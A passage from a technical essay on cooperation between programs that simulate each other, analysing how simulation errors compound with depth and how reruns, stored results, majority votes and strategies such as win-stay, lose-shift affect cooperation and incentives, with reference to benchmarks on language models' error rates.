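Language models could replace some of these simulations by predicting the opponent's behavior from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's benchmark tests one such prediction per strategy. The best model's accuracy fell only from 88% to 84.2% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

Suppose we treat the 12% of wrong answers on the easier version as a symmetric error rate. With ε = 0.1, two copying programs would cooperate at a rate of 0.66 if errors were independent, and 0.94 if they came from a fault shared by every level. We can't tell from the benchmark which figure is closer, because it counts errors across different strategies. In a chain, a model would read the same two programs at every level. If it misreads one of them because the code is confusing, it will probably do so each time.

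*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) comes closer to nested reading. In the game, one player decides whether to share an endowment or keep it all, and each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary English. A language model reads both documents and works out the decision. Some strategies depend on what the other would do. Mirror, for example, shares only with strategies that would share with it.

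Glass had Claude Opus 4.6 judge all 81 ordered pairings of nine strategies, then repeated this with two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 in 97.5% of pairings and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it in 96.3%. The two newer judges agreed with each other in 93.8%. All five disputed pairings involved what Glass calls second-order classifications, such as whether a strategy counts as subsidising defectors.

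These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. Without an answer key, they can't reveal a mistake that all three models made. All three answered that Mirror shares with itself, although Glass points out that mutual refusal would be just as consistent. Mirror's case gives the same equation as the plain copying program, x = x, which has no unique solution. The text therefore doesn't determine the answer, and the models' agreement probably reflects a shared preference for the cooperative outcome.

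### Accuracy at greater depth

Questions about nested beliefs offer a rough test of how accuracy changes with depth. A fourth-order question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,000 questions, 200 at each order from one to five, in which every layer of belief depends on a different event. It tests four leading models, first by asking for a direct answer.

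They also tested a method called HopTrace on the half of the questions based on prose stories. A model reads the story once and records who saw what, and an ordinary program then works out the nested answer from those records. The table compares both results with what independent errors would predict if each layer were right 73.5% of the time, the accuracy on first-order questions:

| Order | Direct answer | Independent errors (0.735ⁿ) | HopTrace |
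|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 54.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 29.2% | 70.3% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 21.5% | 81.0% |

The accuracy of direct answers declines at roughly the predicted overall rate, but the close match at order five is partly luck. You et al. suggest that two of the models did slightly better at order five because the right answer tends to be a location mentioned early in the story. With extended reasoning, accuracy was much higher, at 60.5% for order four and 57.9% for order five.

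The errors also had a pattern that independent mistakes would not produce. In two smaller models that the researchers examined more closely, 75% and 50% of wrong fourth-order answers would have been correct for a shallower question, so the models seem to have stopped reasoning too early.

HopTrace's accuracy doesn't fall steadily with depth. The model can make mistakes when it reads the story, but the program adds none when it combines the records. In a separate check with correct records, the program answered all 90 questions correctly. A misreading therefore resembles a shared fault, since every layer uses the same reading.

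Stopping early would still give the right answer in a chain of cooperative programs, because "cooperate" is correct at every depth. A test of nested simulation therefore has to include some chains that start with defection. Older belief benchmarks have a similar weakness. In one of them, Hi-ToM, You et al. found that only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions needed four separate events.

An error rate measured on single steps may also be too low. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them when they did each task separately. When they had to do both and keep a running total, accuracy fell as the task got longer.

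### Errors in long tasks

AI agents that work through long tasks also build each step on earlier ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) gives a baseline for such tasks that assumes errors are independent. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of a run without errors falls below one half at 69 steps, which is also the half-life of cooperation at α = 0.01. The paper adds that dependence between steps, or recovery from errors, would change the result.

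Errors at different steps of an agent's run are clearly dependent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs. They had labels for every step in only two areas, software engineering and computer use. In software engineering, the chance of a wrong step was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, it was 5.3% after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one.

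These figures are better evidence that old errors persist than that new ones cluster, because many of the later mistakes were consequences of earlier ones. In a chain of copying programs, a program that correctly copies a defection from the level below doesn't make a new error. Wang and colleagues also found that errors persisted in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

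### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Ann's and Ben's programs may rely on different language models, or different coding agents may have written them. This makes errors more independent if the models have different weaknesses, but models often share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, with 71 models, and 42% of the time on the other, with 349 models. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, so as models improve, their errors may become both rarer and less independent.

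Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five fresh answers to each question. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for pairs whose writing differed most. Choosing models that write differently therefore reduces shared mistakes but does not eliminate them.

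Errors can overlap much more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

Programs written by different coding agents can contain the same bug. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by 27 people failed together more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 agent-written programs, tested on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. The same failures appeared across different agents and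 programming languages.

These studies don't establish a value for φ. They compare different models on the same question, whereas a chain may use one model at every level, which should make shared errors more likely. But the measured overlap is usually far from complete, and even a small independent part of the error rate causes most of the failures in a long chain. A designer who doesn't know φ should therefore choose ε as if a substantial part of the error rate were independent.

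### A direct test

None of these experiments runs programs that simulate each other and counts the errors at each level. Duclaux and colleagues focus on programs that search for proofs, and their results on partial information are calculations.

An experimenter could test this directly by fixing the depth, making the bottom program cooperate in half the runs and defect in the other half, and comparing how often the top program cooperates in each half. With independent symmetric errors of 5%, the difference at depth 10 would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percentage points. With a shared fault at the same rate, it would be 100 points at depth 10 and 90 points at depth 11.

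## Repeating simulations to remove errors

Errors that occur independently at each level do the most damage in a long chain, but they are also the easiest to correct. If a chance fault turned "cooperate" into "defect", checking again will probably give a different answer. Ann's program can check again by rereading the output of a finished simulation, rerunning Ben's program on the same random tape, or running Ben's program on a new tape.

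The three methods deal with different problems:

| Problem | Rereading | Rerunning on the same tape | Fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's program misreads an output now and then | Corrected | Corrected | Corrected |
| A chance fault occurs during the simulation | Not corrected | Corrected | Corrected |
| Ann has an outdated copy of Ben's program | Not corrected | Not corrected | Not corrected |
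| Ben's program chooses its move at random | Same choice each time | Same choice each time | New choice each time |

The last row isn't an error, but it turns out to matter most for the incentives.

Majority voting is the obvious way to combine several answers. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied networks whose parts each fail with a small probability. He built every network in triplicate and followed whatever two of the three copies agreed on. If each answer is wrong with probability δ, independently, then the majority is wrong with probability

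3δ²(1 − δ) + δ³ = 3δ² − 2δ³.

For δ = 0.01 this is 0.03%.

Rereading takes the least computation of these methods because it starts no new simulations. In the earlier example, a run fault turns cooperation into defection 2% of the time, and the program above misreads either move 1% of the time. Reading each output three times lowers β from 1% to 0.03%, but α only falls from 2.96% to 2.03% because rereading doesn't correct run faults. With ε = 0.1, two copying programs would defect against each other 15.4% of the time instead of 19.6%.

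### Fresh runs may never end

A program that takes a majority of three fresh runs starts three simulations whenever it doesn't ground. If its opponent does the same, each of those may start three more. Cooper and colleagues prove that if each program starts more than one simulation on average, and the simulations draw their random numbers independently, the process has a positive chance of never ending. With a grounding probability of ε, the average here is 3(1 − ε), so the programs are sure to halt only if ε is at least 2/3.

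Below that limit they usually don't halt. Let h be the probability that a program halts. Either it grounds, or all three of its simulations have to halt:

h = ε + (1 − ε)h³.

One solution is h = 1. Dividing out the factor h − 1 leaves h² + h = ε/(1 − ε), which has one positive solution. The true halting probability is the smaller of these two solutions, because the chance of finishing within a given number of levels starts at ε and increases with the number of levels, converging to the first solution above ε.

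| ε | Chance of halting with three fresh runs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 0.3 | 0.324 |
| 0.5 | 0.618 |
| 0.6 | 0.823 |
| 2/3 | 1 |

At ε = 0.1, the program halts only slightly more often than it grounds immediately. At exactly ε = 2/3, it always halts, but the expected number of simulations is infinite because each depth has an average of one simulation. At ε = 0.7, the expected number of simulations is 9.

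A program can skip the third run if the first two agree. This lowers the limit to slightly above one half, which is still very high. As Filan said in the AXRP interview, a program with ε above one half isn't really simulating much. It also has little need for a vote, because with ε = 2/3 and symmetric errors of 1%, the ordinary copying program already cooperates with itself 99.5% of the time.

### A majority vote barely punishes rare defection

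Fresh runs have a second problem, which would remain even if they always halted. Suppose there are no errors, Ben's program takes a majority of three fresh runs with ε = 2/3, and Ann submits a program that defects with probability s (a new use of the letter). Each of Ben's simulations returns "defect" with probability s, so the majority is "defect" with probability 3s² − 2s³. Ben's program acts on the vote only a third of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann saves s by cooperating less and loses 3 × ⅓ × (3s² − 2s³), so her gain is

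s − 3s² + 2s³.

This is positive for every s between 0 and one half, and peaks at about 0.096 when s is about 0.21. At that value of s, Ann's payoff rises from 2 to 2.10, while Ben's falls from 2 to 1.40.

The same cubic appears in von Neumann's lectures, where it measures how well a majority vote restores a degraded signal. The vote helps most when about 21% of the lines carry the wrong value, reducing that share by 9.6 percentage points. A majority vote over fresh runs removes Ann's occasional defections in the same way, as if they were noise.

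Changing ε doesn't help. If Ann defects with a small probability s, two of three fresh runs will almost never both catch her. Her punishment is proportional to s² while her saving is proportional to s, so the saving is larger when s is small enough.

Total defection is also hard to deter. As before, Ann gains from it unless (1 − ε)b ≥ c, but halting now requires 1 − ε to be at most one third. Both conditions can hold only if b is at least 3c. The running example just meets them when ε = 2/3, but the expected running time is then infinite.

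### Stricter rules and one-sided checking

Ben's program could instead defect if any of its fresh runs returns "defect". With two runs, a small increase in Ann's chance of defecting raises Ben's by 2(1 − ε) times as much. But 2(1 − ε) is also the average number of simulations his program starts, so it can't exceed 1 if both programs work this way. A program that uses a single run and a tiny ε responds almost as strongly. Defecting after any "defect" result also makes errors worse. If each run has a 1% chance of falsely returning "defect", the chance that at least one of the two does so is about 2%.

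The strict rule is more useful if only one player needs to simulate. In a trust game described by Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending the money doubles it to $6, and player 2 can then be greedy and keep it all, or be fair and return $4. Player 2's program always plays fair and simulates nothing. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice on independent tapes and sends the money only if both runs are fair.

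If player 2 were greedy with probability q, player 1 would send the money with probability (1 − q)². Player 2 would then earn

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2(1 − 3q² + 2q³),

which is never more than the $2 from always being fair. One simulation wouldn't be enough. Player 2 would earn (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which reaches $2.25 at q = ¼.

Because player 2's program starts no simulations, player 1 can run it as often as she likes. Oesterheld suggested 10,000 times in the interview with Filan. With that many runs, player 1 can easily allow for errors if she knows their rate. A 1% false defection rate should produce about 100 reports of "defect", give or take 10, so a count of 600 would point to real defection.

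The arrangement doesn't carry over to the donation game, because Ann does best there by defecting against a program that always cooperates. In the trust game, player 1 earns $4 by sending the money to a fair player and $3 by keeping it, so she has no reason to keep it.

Two programs can both take several fresh samples of each other and still halt if they restrict where the samples come from. Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that first draws its own position in the simulated history, then samples its opponent several times at earlier positions only. The number of nested simulation levels can't exceed the position it drew, so the process ends. Cooper and colleagues leave open which equilibria such programs can sustain. A program that takes a majority vote over the samples would still tolerate rare defection, because the opponent makes a new random choice in each sample.

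### Voting over reruns on the same tape

Rerunning Ben's program on the same tape avoids both problems. The tape determines whether his program grounds and which tapes it passes to its own simulations, so all three reruns reach the same depth, and they halt with probability 1 for any positive ε. If Ben's program defects on 5% of tapes, all three reruns should return "defect" on those tapes, so the vote would still give Ann's program "defect" 5% of the time.

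These reruns also meet von Neumann's two conditions for a majority vote to reduce errors. The inputs must fail independently, and they must all be the same when everything works. Fresh runs of a program that randomises violate the second condition.

Now let every program in the chain vote over three reruns. Assume symmetric errors at rate δ, independent in every run. Let u be the chance that a single report is wrong, meaning that it differs from what a chain without errors would produce. The program that receives three such reports gets the wrong majority with probability 3u² − 2u³. A report on that program then has its own chance of error, so at the next level

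u′ = δ + (1 − 2δ)(3u² − 2u³).

This is von Neumann's recursion for a majority component that itself fails with probability δ.

It is easier to see what happens if we track how much better than a coin toss a report is. Put u = ½ − y. Substituting this into the recursion and cancelling gives

y′ = λy(3/2 − 2y²), where λ = 1 − 2δ.

When y is small, the vote multiplies it by about 3/2 and the errors multiply it by λ. If λ is below 2/3, y shrinks at every level and the reports end up no better than coin tosses. If λ is above 2/3, y settles where λ(3/2 − 2y²) = 1, which gives

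y² = 3/4 − 1/(2λ).

So the vote can preserve cooperation at any depth only if λ > 2/3, or δ < 1/6.

The program's own move is more reliable than a single report because it follows the majority. At δ = 0.01, it defects with probability 0.030% at depth 1 and 0.032% in a very long chain. Without voting, a chain of depth 100 ends in defection 43% of the time. For other error rates, the chance of defection in a very long chain is:

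| Symmetric error rate (δ) | One run per level | Majority of three reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.8% |
| 15% | 50% | 23% |
| 1/6 or more | 50% | 50% |

No other way of combining the three reports would raise the limit. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) proves that when noisy three-input components have error rates of 1/6 or more, neither majority voting nor any other choice of components can reliably preserve one bit through many layers.

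More reruns help. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact noise limit for reliable computation using gates with any odd number of inputs. The limit is about 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven.

Voting can't remove errors that affect every rerun in the same way, but removing the independent errors is often enough. Suppose the only errors are false defections at a total rate of 1%, and half of them come from a fault shared by the whole run. With ε = 0.01, the programs would cooperate 66% of the time without reruns and about 99.5% of the time with three reruns per level. Nearly all the remaining defections would come from the shared fault.

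### When errors go only one way

If false defections are the only errors, a majority vote is a poor choice. Let w be the chance that a report correctly says "cooperate". Then

w′ = (1 − α)(3w² − 2w³).

For w to settle above zero, we need (1 − α)w(3 − 2w) = 1 for some w. The maximum of w(3 − 2w) is 9/8, at w = ¾, so α can be at most 1/9, which is lower than the 1/6 limit for symmetric errors. If α is above 1/9, cooperation in a long chain disappears completely.

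A better rule is to cooperate if any rerun returns "cooperate". When β is zero, a report of cooperation is never false, so one is enough. With α = 0.01, three reruns of a cooperative program would all be wrong only once in a million cases.

Crashes are even easier to correct, because the program can detect them and needs to repeat only the runs that crashed. If 1% of runs crash by chance, repeating them adds about 1% to the number of runs at each level. Even at depth 100, the deepest program runs only about 2.7 times on average.

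When a simulation crashes, Ann's program should repeat it on the same tape. If it drew a new tape instead, Ben could submit a program designed to crash on every tape where he wants to defect. When the rules count a crash as defection, he would defect in the real game, while Ann's program would keep drawing new tapes until it got a run in which his cooperated. With the same tape, Ben's program would crash every time, and Ann's could record "defect" after a few attempts.

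### Errors as a source of random numbers

Voting over reruns also changes the incentives. With ε = 0.1 and symmetric errors of 1% again, two copying programs that use one run per level defect 7.6% of the time, and Ann can raise her payoff by 0.13 by switching to a program that always cooperates. With three reruns per level, the copying programs defect about 0.03% of the time. The same switch would then lower Ann's payoff by about 0.0002, because Ben's vote already corrects most of her program's accidental defections, and she keeps the payoff she would have given up by cooperating.

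However, this gives Ann a reason to defect "accidentally" more often. She can't do it with ordinary random numbers, because Ben's program controls the tape and would get the same choice in every rerun. But the tape doesn't control errors. Her program could run six simulations of a trivial program that always cooperates, and defect if any of the six reports is "defect". It would then defect 5.9% of the time, independently in each of Ben's reruns, so two of the three would rarely both show a defection. Ann's payoff would rise from 2.00 to 2.02.

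The gain is small, but it means that two of these voting programs do not form an exact equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues face a similar difficulty when players have private random numbers as well as shared ones. Their programs can detect that a simulated program has read its private numbers and punish it. Errors are harder to punish because they also happen to programs that aren't designed to exploit them.

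### Running time and stored results

The main drawback of rerunning is the time it takes. Each program runs the one below it three times, so the program at the bottom of a chain of depth n runs 3ⁿ times. When ε = 0.1, the mean depth is 9, and a chain of that depth needs 29,523 simulations, including 19,683 of the deepest program. About a quarter of chains would need more than a million simulations. The expected number of simulations is the sum of (3(1 − ε))ⁿ over n ≥ 1, which is infinite unless ε is above 2/3, even though every chain eventually ends.

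Von Neumann found the same growth in his networks, which roughly tripled in size with each extra step, and called the procedure impractical. Skipping the third run when the first two agree reduces the growth per level from a factor of 3 to about 2.02 at δ = 0.01. The deepest program then runs about 560 times at depth 9, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with depth.

Most programs that simulate repeatedly can avoid this growth by memoisation (reusing stored results). Cooper and colleagues prove that, without memoisation, their programs have an infinite expected running time if at least two of them have ε below one half. They also prove that the expected running time is finite with memoisation. Their programs request many identical simulations, which need to be run only once if simulations are perfect.

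Errors give a program a reason to repeat a simulation, but memoisation prevents the repeats. A program that requests three reruns on the same tape gets one run and two copies of its result, so the vote is unanimous whether the result is right or wrong. Rereading the stored result can still correct a misreading, but not a fault that occurred before the result was stored.

A compromise is to store three separately computed results at every level. Each run at the next level up reads all three and follows the majority, so a chain of depth n needs only 3n runs. Suppose errors occur only during the runs, not when the results are read. At each level, the probability that at least two of the three results are wrong is 3δ² − 2δ³, and when this happens, every run above them starts from the same wrong majority. Errors still compound, as in the ordinary copying program, but at a rate of 0.03% per level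 instead of 1%.

Putting this smaller rate into the formula for self-play gives the following results for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, where the mean depth is 99:

| Method | Simulations at depth 99 | Defection in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| One run per level | 99 | 33% |
| Three reruns, one stored result | 99 | 33% |
| Three stored results | 297 | 2.8% |
| Five stored results | 495 | 0.1% |
| Three reruns, nothing stored | more than 10⁴⁷ | 0.03% |

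Five stored results per level remove nearly all the errors for five times the work of a single chain.

Von Neumann's own solution, which he called multiplexing, was similar. Every message travels on a large bundle of lines, and the network repeatedly restores agreement within the bundle. When each component failed 0.5% of the time, 1,000 lines still left a 2.7% chance of malfunction, and it took 10,000 to bring this down to about one in six billion. The bundles had to be this large partly because the components that restored agreement failed as often as all the others. Counting three or five stored moves is much simpler than simulating an opponent, so a program's voting step should be far more reliable than its simulations.

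Storing results also changes which theoretical limits apply. Hajek and Weller's proof covers only networks in which each output feeds a single component, whereas a stored result feeds several. For networks that reuse outputs, Evans and Schulman cite a looser bound from their earlier work, under which reliable computation is impossible at error rates of about 21% or more if every component has three inputs.

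Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, explains where bounds of this kind come from. With symmetric errors, each noisy step preserves at most a fraction λ² of the information about the original signal, but every path through the network can carry some of it. With three inputs per component, there are up to 3ⁿ paths through n levels, so the total fraction that survives is at most (3λ²)ⁿ. If 3λ² is below 1, this bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, however the programs combine their stored results.

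## Programs that react to the whole simulated history

A copying program acts on one reported move, so it treats an isolated defection the same as the latest in a long run. A program that also received the earlier moves could forgive an isolated defection but punish repeated ones. But a longer history contains more reports, and any of them could be wrong.

The original copying program can't look up both players' previous moves, because programs that each start two simulations may never halt. Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop at the same point on the random tape:

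```
HISTORY-READING PROGRAM
Input: the other players' programs and a random tape

n = how many numbers on the tape come before the first one below ε
for step = 1 to n:
    for each player, including this one:
        run that player's program on the same tape,
            with the first n + 1 − step numbers removed
        record its move
return the move that the policy chooses after this record
```

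Suppose ε = 0.1 and Ann's tape begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so n = 2, and Ann's program acts at step 3 of an imaginary repeated game. It first runs both programs on the tape from 0.04 onwards. Both ground immediately, and their opening moves are step 1. It then runs both on the tape from 0.35 onwards. Each looks up step 1 and responds to it, and these responses are step 2. Ann's policy then chooses a move based on both steps.

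The policy can be any computable rule for a repeated game. A simulated program can't determine how many steps come after its own, so it can't choose to cooperate only when another program will observe its action.

### Shared and private random numbers

If a public source gives both players the same tape, Ann's and Ben's actual programs act at the same step and have simulated the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. If ε is small enough, the programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their moves, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold them to. In the proof, the programs permanently punish the first player who deviates, although the paper notes that they could stop once the deviation no longer benefits that player.

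Filan worried that everyone would have to agree on the same scheme for drawing steps. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback of the design. Programs with slightly different values of ε still halt, but their interaction no longer exactly matches a repeated game.

Without a public source of randomness, each program passes its own tape to the programs it simulates. Ann's simulated history is then internally consistent, but Ben's actual program has simulated a different one. Oesterheld describes two players who want to punish a third, Alice. In one player's simulation, they both catch and punish her, while in the other's, everyone cooperates, so only one of them punishes her in the real game.

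This doesn't matter in the donation game, because its payoffs are additive and the folk theorem still holds for such games if the players' moves are independent. The theorem fails in the game with three pirates. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 gold pieces instead of 10. The other two can prevent this if both hire lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer alone has no effect.

Cooper and colleagues show that no programs that learn about each other only through simulation can sustain full cooperation here. Suppose pirate 1 defects from some step onwards, and chooses the latest step that still lets her defect with probability at least ¾. To deter her, pirate 2 must catch her with probability at least ¾. He can only see her defection from a later step, so he must have at least a ¾ chance of being at one. But then he could defect at those later steps, and to deter him, pirate 1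 would need at least a ¾ chance of being at a step later still. This contradicts the assumption that she chose the latest possible step.

### Permanent punishment

Suppose Ann and Ben both use a policy that cooperates until a defection appears in the history and then defects forever. The only errors are false defections, which occur at rate α.

In the best case, every simulated move goes into one record, and all later programs read that record without further errors. At depth n, the record holds 2n moves. Ann's program cooperates only if all of them are right, which has probability (1 − α)²ⁿ.

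Now suppose each program reads the stored moves separately and makes its own mistakes. Ann's actual program reads 2n moves. The two programs one step earlier read 2(n − 1) moves each, and so on down to the start. The total is

2n + 4[(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1] = 2n + 2n(n − 1) = 2n².

One false report is enough to make the program that receives it defect, and every later program then responds to that defection. All 2n² reports must therefore be right. With α = 0.01, the chances of cooperation are:

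| Depth | Copying program | Permanent punishment, one record | Permanent punishment, separate reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.818 | 0.134 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.366 | less than 10⁻²¹ |
| Average at ε = 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.481 |
| Average at ε = 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.337 | 0.065 |

If the programs stored nothing and reran every simulation, 3ⁿ − 1 reports would have to be right, or 59,048 at depth 10.

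One record has an advantage for incentives if both players' actual programs read it. Let V be a player's expected total payoff in the matching repeated game while the record is clean. Then V = (b − c) + (1 − ε)(1 − α)²V. A player who defects gets b once and nothing afterwards. Defecting doesn't pay if V ≥ b, which rearranges to

(1 − ε)(1 − α)²b ≥ c.

When this holds, permanent punishment is an exact equilibrium, unlike copying with false defections. Once a defection is recorded, each player knows the other will defect from then on, so neither gains by forgiving it, even if both suspect it was an error.

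Shared random numbers alone don't guarantee a common record, because Ann's and Ben's machines can make different errors while simulating the same steps. In the pirate game, a pirate with a false defection in his record would be the only one to hire a lawyer and would lose a gold piece for nothing. If a real defection were missing from one record, the defector would keep her 14 pieces.

Strategies with a long memory don't have to be this fragile. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* examines strategies for repeated games that respond to several of the other player's past moves. Almost all the cooperative strategies it describes remain approximate equilibria when there is a very small chance that a player makes the wrong move.

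### Tracing one false report

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned a good payoff and switches if it didn't. In the running example, 2 and 3 are good payoffs, while 0 and −1 are bad, so the strategy cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous step. It depends on its own last move as well as the opponent's, so the original copying program can't play it.

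Suppose Ann's simulated program at step 2 misreads Ben's opening cooperation as a defection, and there are no other errors. The table gives Ann's move first:

| Step | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| 2 | Defect, cooperate | Defect, cooperate |
| 3 | Cooperate, defect | Defect, defect |
| 4 | Defect, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
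| 5 | Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, cooperate |

Under tit for tat, the players take turns defecting until another error occurs. Under win-stay, lose-shift, Ann's defection earns 3 at step 2, so her program repeats it. Ben's cooperation earns −1, so his program switches to defection. Both then get 0 at step 3, so both programs switch back to cooperation at step 4.

If the false report is in a common record, win-stay, lose-shift recovers one step sooner. Both programs read that Ben's program defected at step 1, although it actually cooperated. At step 2, Ann's program switches to defection and Ben's repeats the move in the record, so both defect. Both cooperate again at step 3.

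### Why old errors cancel

Under win-stay, lose-shift with symmetric errors, cooperation stops falling after two levels. A program cooperates if the two moves it reads match and defects otherwise, so one wrong report reverses its choice and two wrong reports cancel out.

The two programs one step earlier both responded to the same pair of moves. Anything that happened before then affects both of them in the same way, so it can't change whether their moves match. Only six reports matter, namely the two that the actual program reads and the two that each of the earlier programs reads. The actual program cooperates if an even number of the six are wrong. At every depth of 2 or more, the probability of this is

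½ + ½λ⁶.

With 1% errors, a program that reacts to the whole simulated history cooperates with probability 0.943, the same as a copying program at depth 6. Its rate is still 0.943 at depth 100, where a copying program's rate is 0.566. If the two programs share a common record, they always make the same move as each other, so only the two latest entries matter. The chance of cooperation is then ½ + ½λ², or 0.980.

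The cancellation depends on memoisation. If each program reran the earlier steps separately, the two programs might respond to different histories, and old errors would no longer affect them equally.

When ε = 0.01, the cooperation rate averaged over depth is 0.944 with separate reading and 0.668 with copying. A designer who uses win-stay, lose-shift can therefore make ε small and still keep most of the cooperation.

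### What win-stay, lose-shift requires

Suppose there are no errors and Ann defects once before returning to win-stay, lose-shift. She saves c immediately. In the next step both players defect, which costs her b − c, and then cooperation resumes. The next step happens with probability 1 − ε, so defecting doesn't pay if

(1 − ε)(b − c) ≥ c.

A program that always defects against win-stay, lose-shift earns b in every second step. Comparing this with steady cooperation gives the same condition. In the running example, ε can be at most ½, compared with ⅔ for copying. Since ε must be positive, b must also exceed 2c, so with b = 1.2 and c = 1, copying can deter defection but win-stay, lose-shift can't. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* describes a similar requirement in repeated games, where win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if the benefit-to-cost ratio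 is high enough and errors are rare enough.

Errors tighten the condition. With a common record, a defection reduces the chance that the recorded moves match from ½ + ½λ² to ½ − ½λ², a difference of λ². A match makes the next step worth b − c more to Ann and has no effect on later steps. The condition is therefore

(1 − ε)λ²(b − c) ≥ c,

which lowers the limit on ε from 0.5 to about 0.48 at a 1% error rate.

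Nowak and Sigmund (1993) report in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* that win-stay, lose-shift, which they call Pavlov, did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations. They attribute this to two advantages over tit for tat: Pavlov corrects occasional mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators.

The second advantage removes Ann's incentive to stop simulating. With separate reading, ε = 0.1 and 1% errors, two win-stay, lose-shift programs earn 1.90 each. If Ann switches to unconditional cooperation, she earns 1.61. Eventually an error makes Ben's program defect against her, which earns him 3, so his program keeps defecting until another error occurs. Under copying, the same switch would raise her payoff by 0.13.

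Unconditional defectors are a bigger problem, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out for repeated games. Win-stay, lose-shift switches back to cooperation after every mutual defection, so it cooperates with a defector about half the time. At ε = 0.1, the defector earns 1.58 against it and 0.33 against a copying program. If 10% of opponents always defect, win-stay, lose-shift earns Ann about 1.65 at ε = 0.01. Copying earns her 1.20 at that ε, but 1.73 at the best ε.

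### Contrition

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) examine contrite tit for tat, another strategy that recovers from mistakes, in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. The strategy keeps track of each player's standing. A player who defects without provocation loses good standing and regains it by cooperating. The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and the other player isn't. It recovers when a player makes the wrong move by accident, but not when a player misperceives a move. Two players who disagree about who defected first keep retaliating, as they would under tit for tat.

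Programs that reread the history at every step should avoid this problem. Suppose Ann's simulated program again misreads Ben's opening move and defects at step 2. The misreading isn't carried over to step 3, when her program will probably read Ben's opening move correctly and classify Ann's defection as unprovoked. It therefore cooperates at step 3 while Ben's program retaliates, and both cooperate from step 4.

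When both programs play contrite tit for tat and errors are rare, at rate δ, each program defects with a probability of about 2δ. Half of these defections come from its own misreadings, and half are responses to the other program's misreadings. At a 1% error rate, each defects about 2% of the time, compared with 5.7% for win-stay, lose-shift in a long history. Contrite tit for tat also keeps defecting against a player who always defects.

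### Three players and the wrong culprit

In the three-player game of Cooper and colleagues, player 1 can take 3 from player 2 and give it to player 3, or the reverse. A program that reads the simulated history can identify which of them defected first, so player 1 punishes that player. Players 2 and 3 also defect once anyone has defected. Without errors, these policies deter defection if ε is below 1/6.

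To see what errors do to this limit, suppose first that players 1 and 3 each decide whether to punish player 2 on the basis of one report about her. A defection still gains her 5 and the two punishments together still cost her 6, but each punishment now becomes more likely by only (1 − ε)λ. The condition becomes

6(1 − ε)λ ≥ 5.

With symmetric errors of 1%, the limit on ε falls from 0.167 to 0.150. At error rates above 1/12, or about 8.3%, no value of ε works. In the running example, copying tolerates error rates of up to one third.

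Errors can also direct the punishment at the wrong player. Suppose nobody has defected, but player 3's simulated program misreads player 2's opening move as a defection and defects in response at step 2. At step 3, player 1's program correctly finds that player 3 defected first and punishes player 3, so the money goes to player 2, whose move caused the misunderstanding.

In the interview, Filan asked how a program could distinguish a player who is punishing someone from one who simply defects. Oesterheld replied that the simulated history would also contain the defection that the player was punishing. In this case the history contains no such defection, because player 3 misread what happened.

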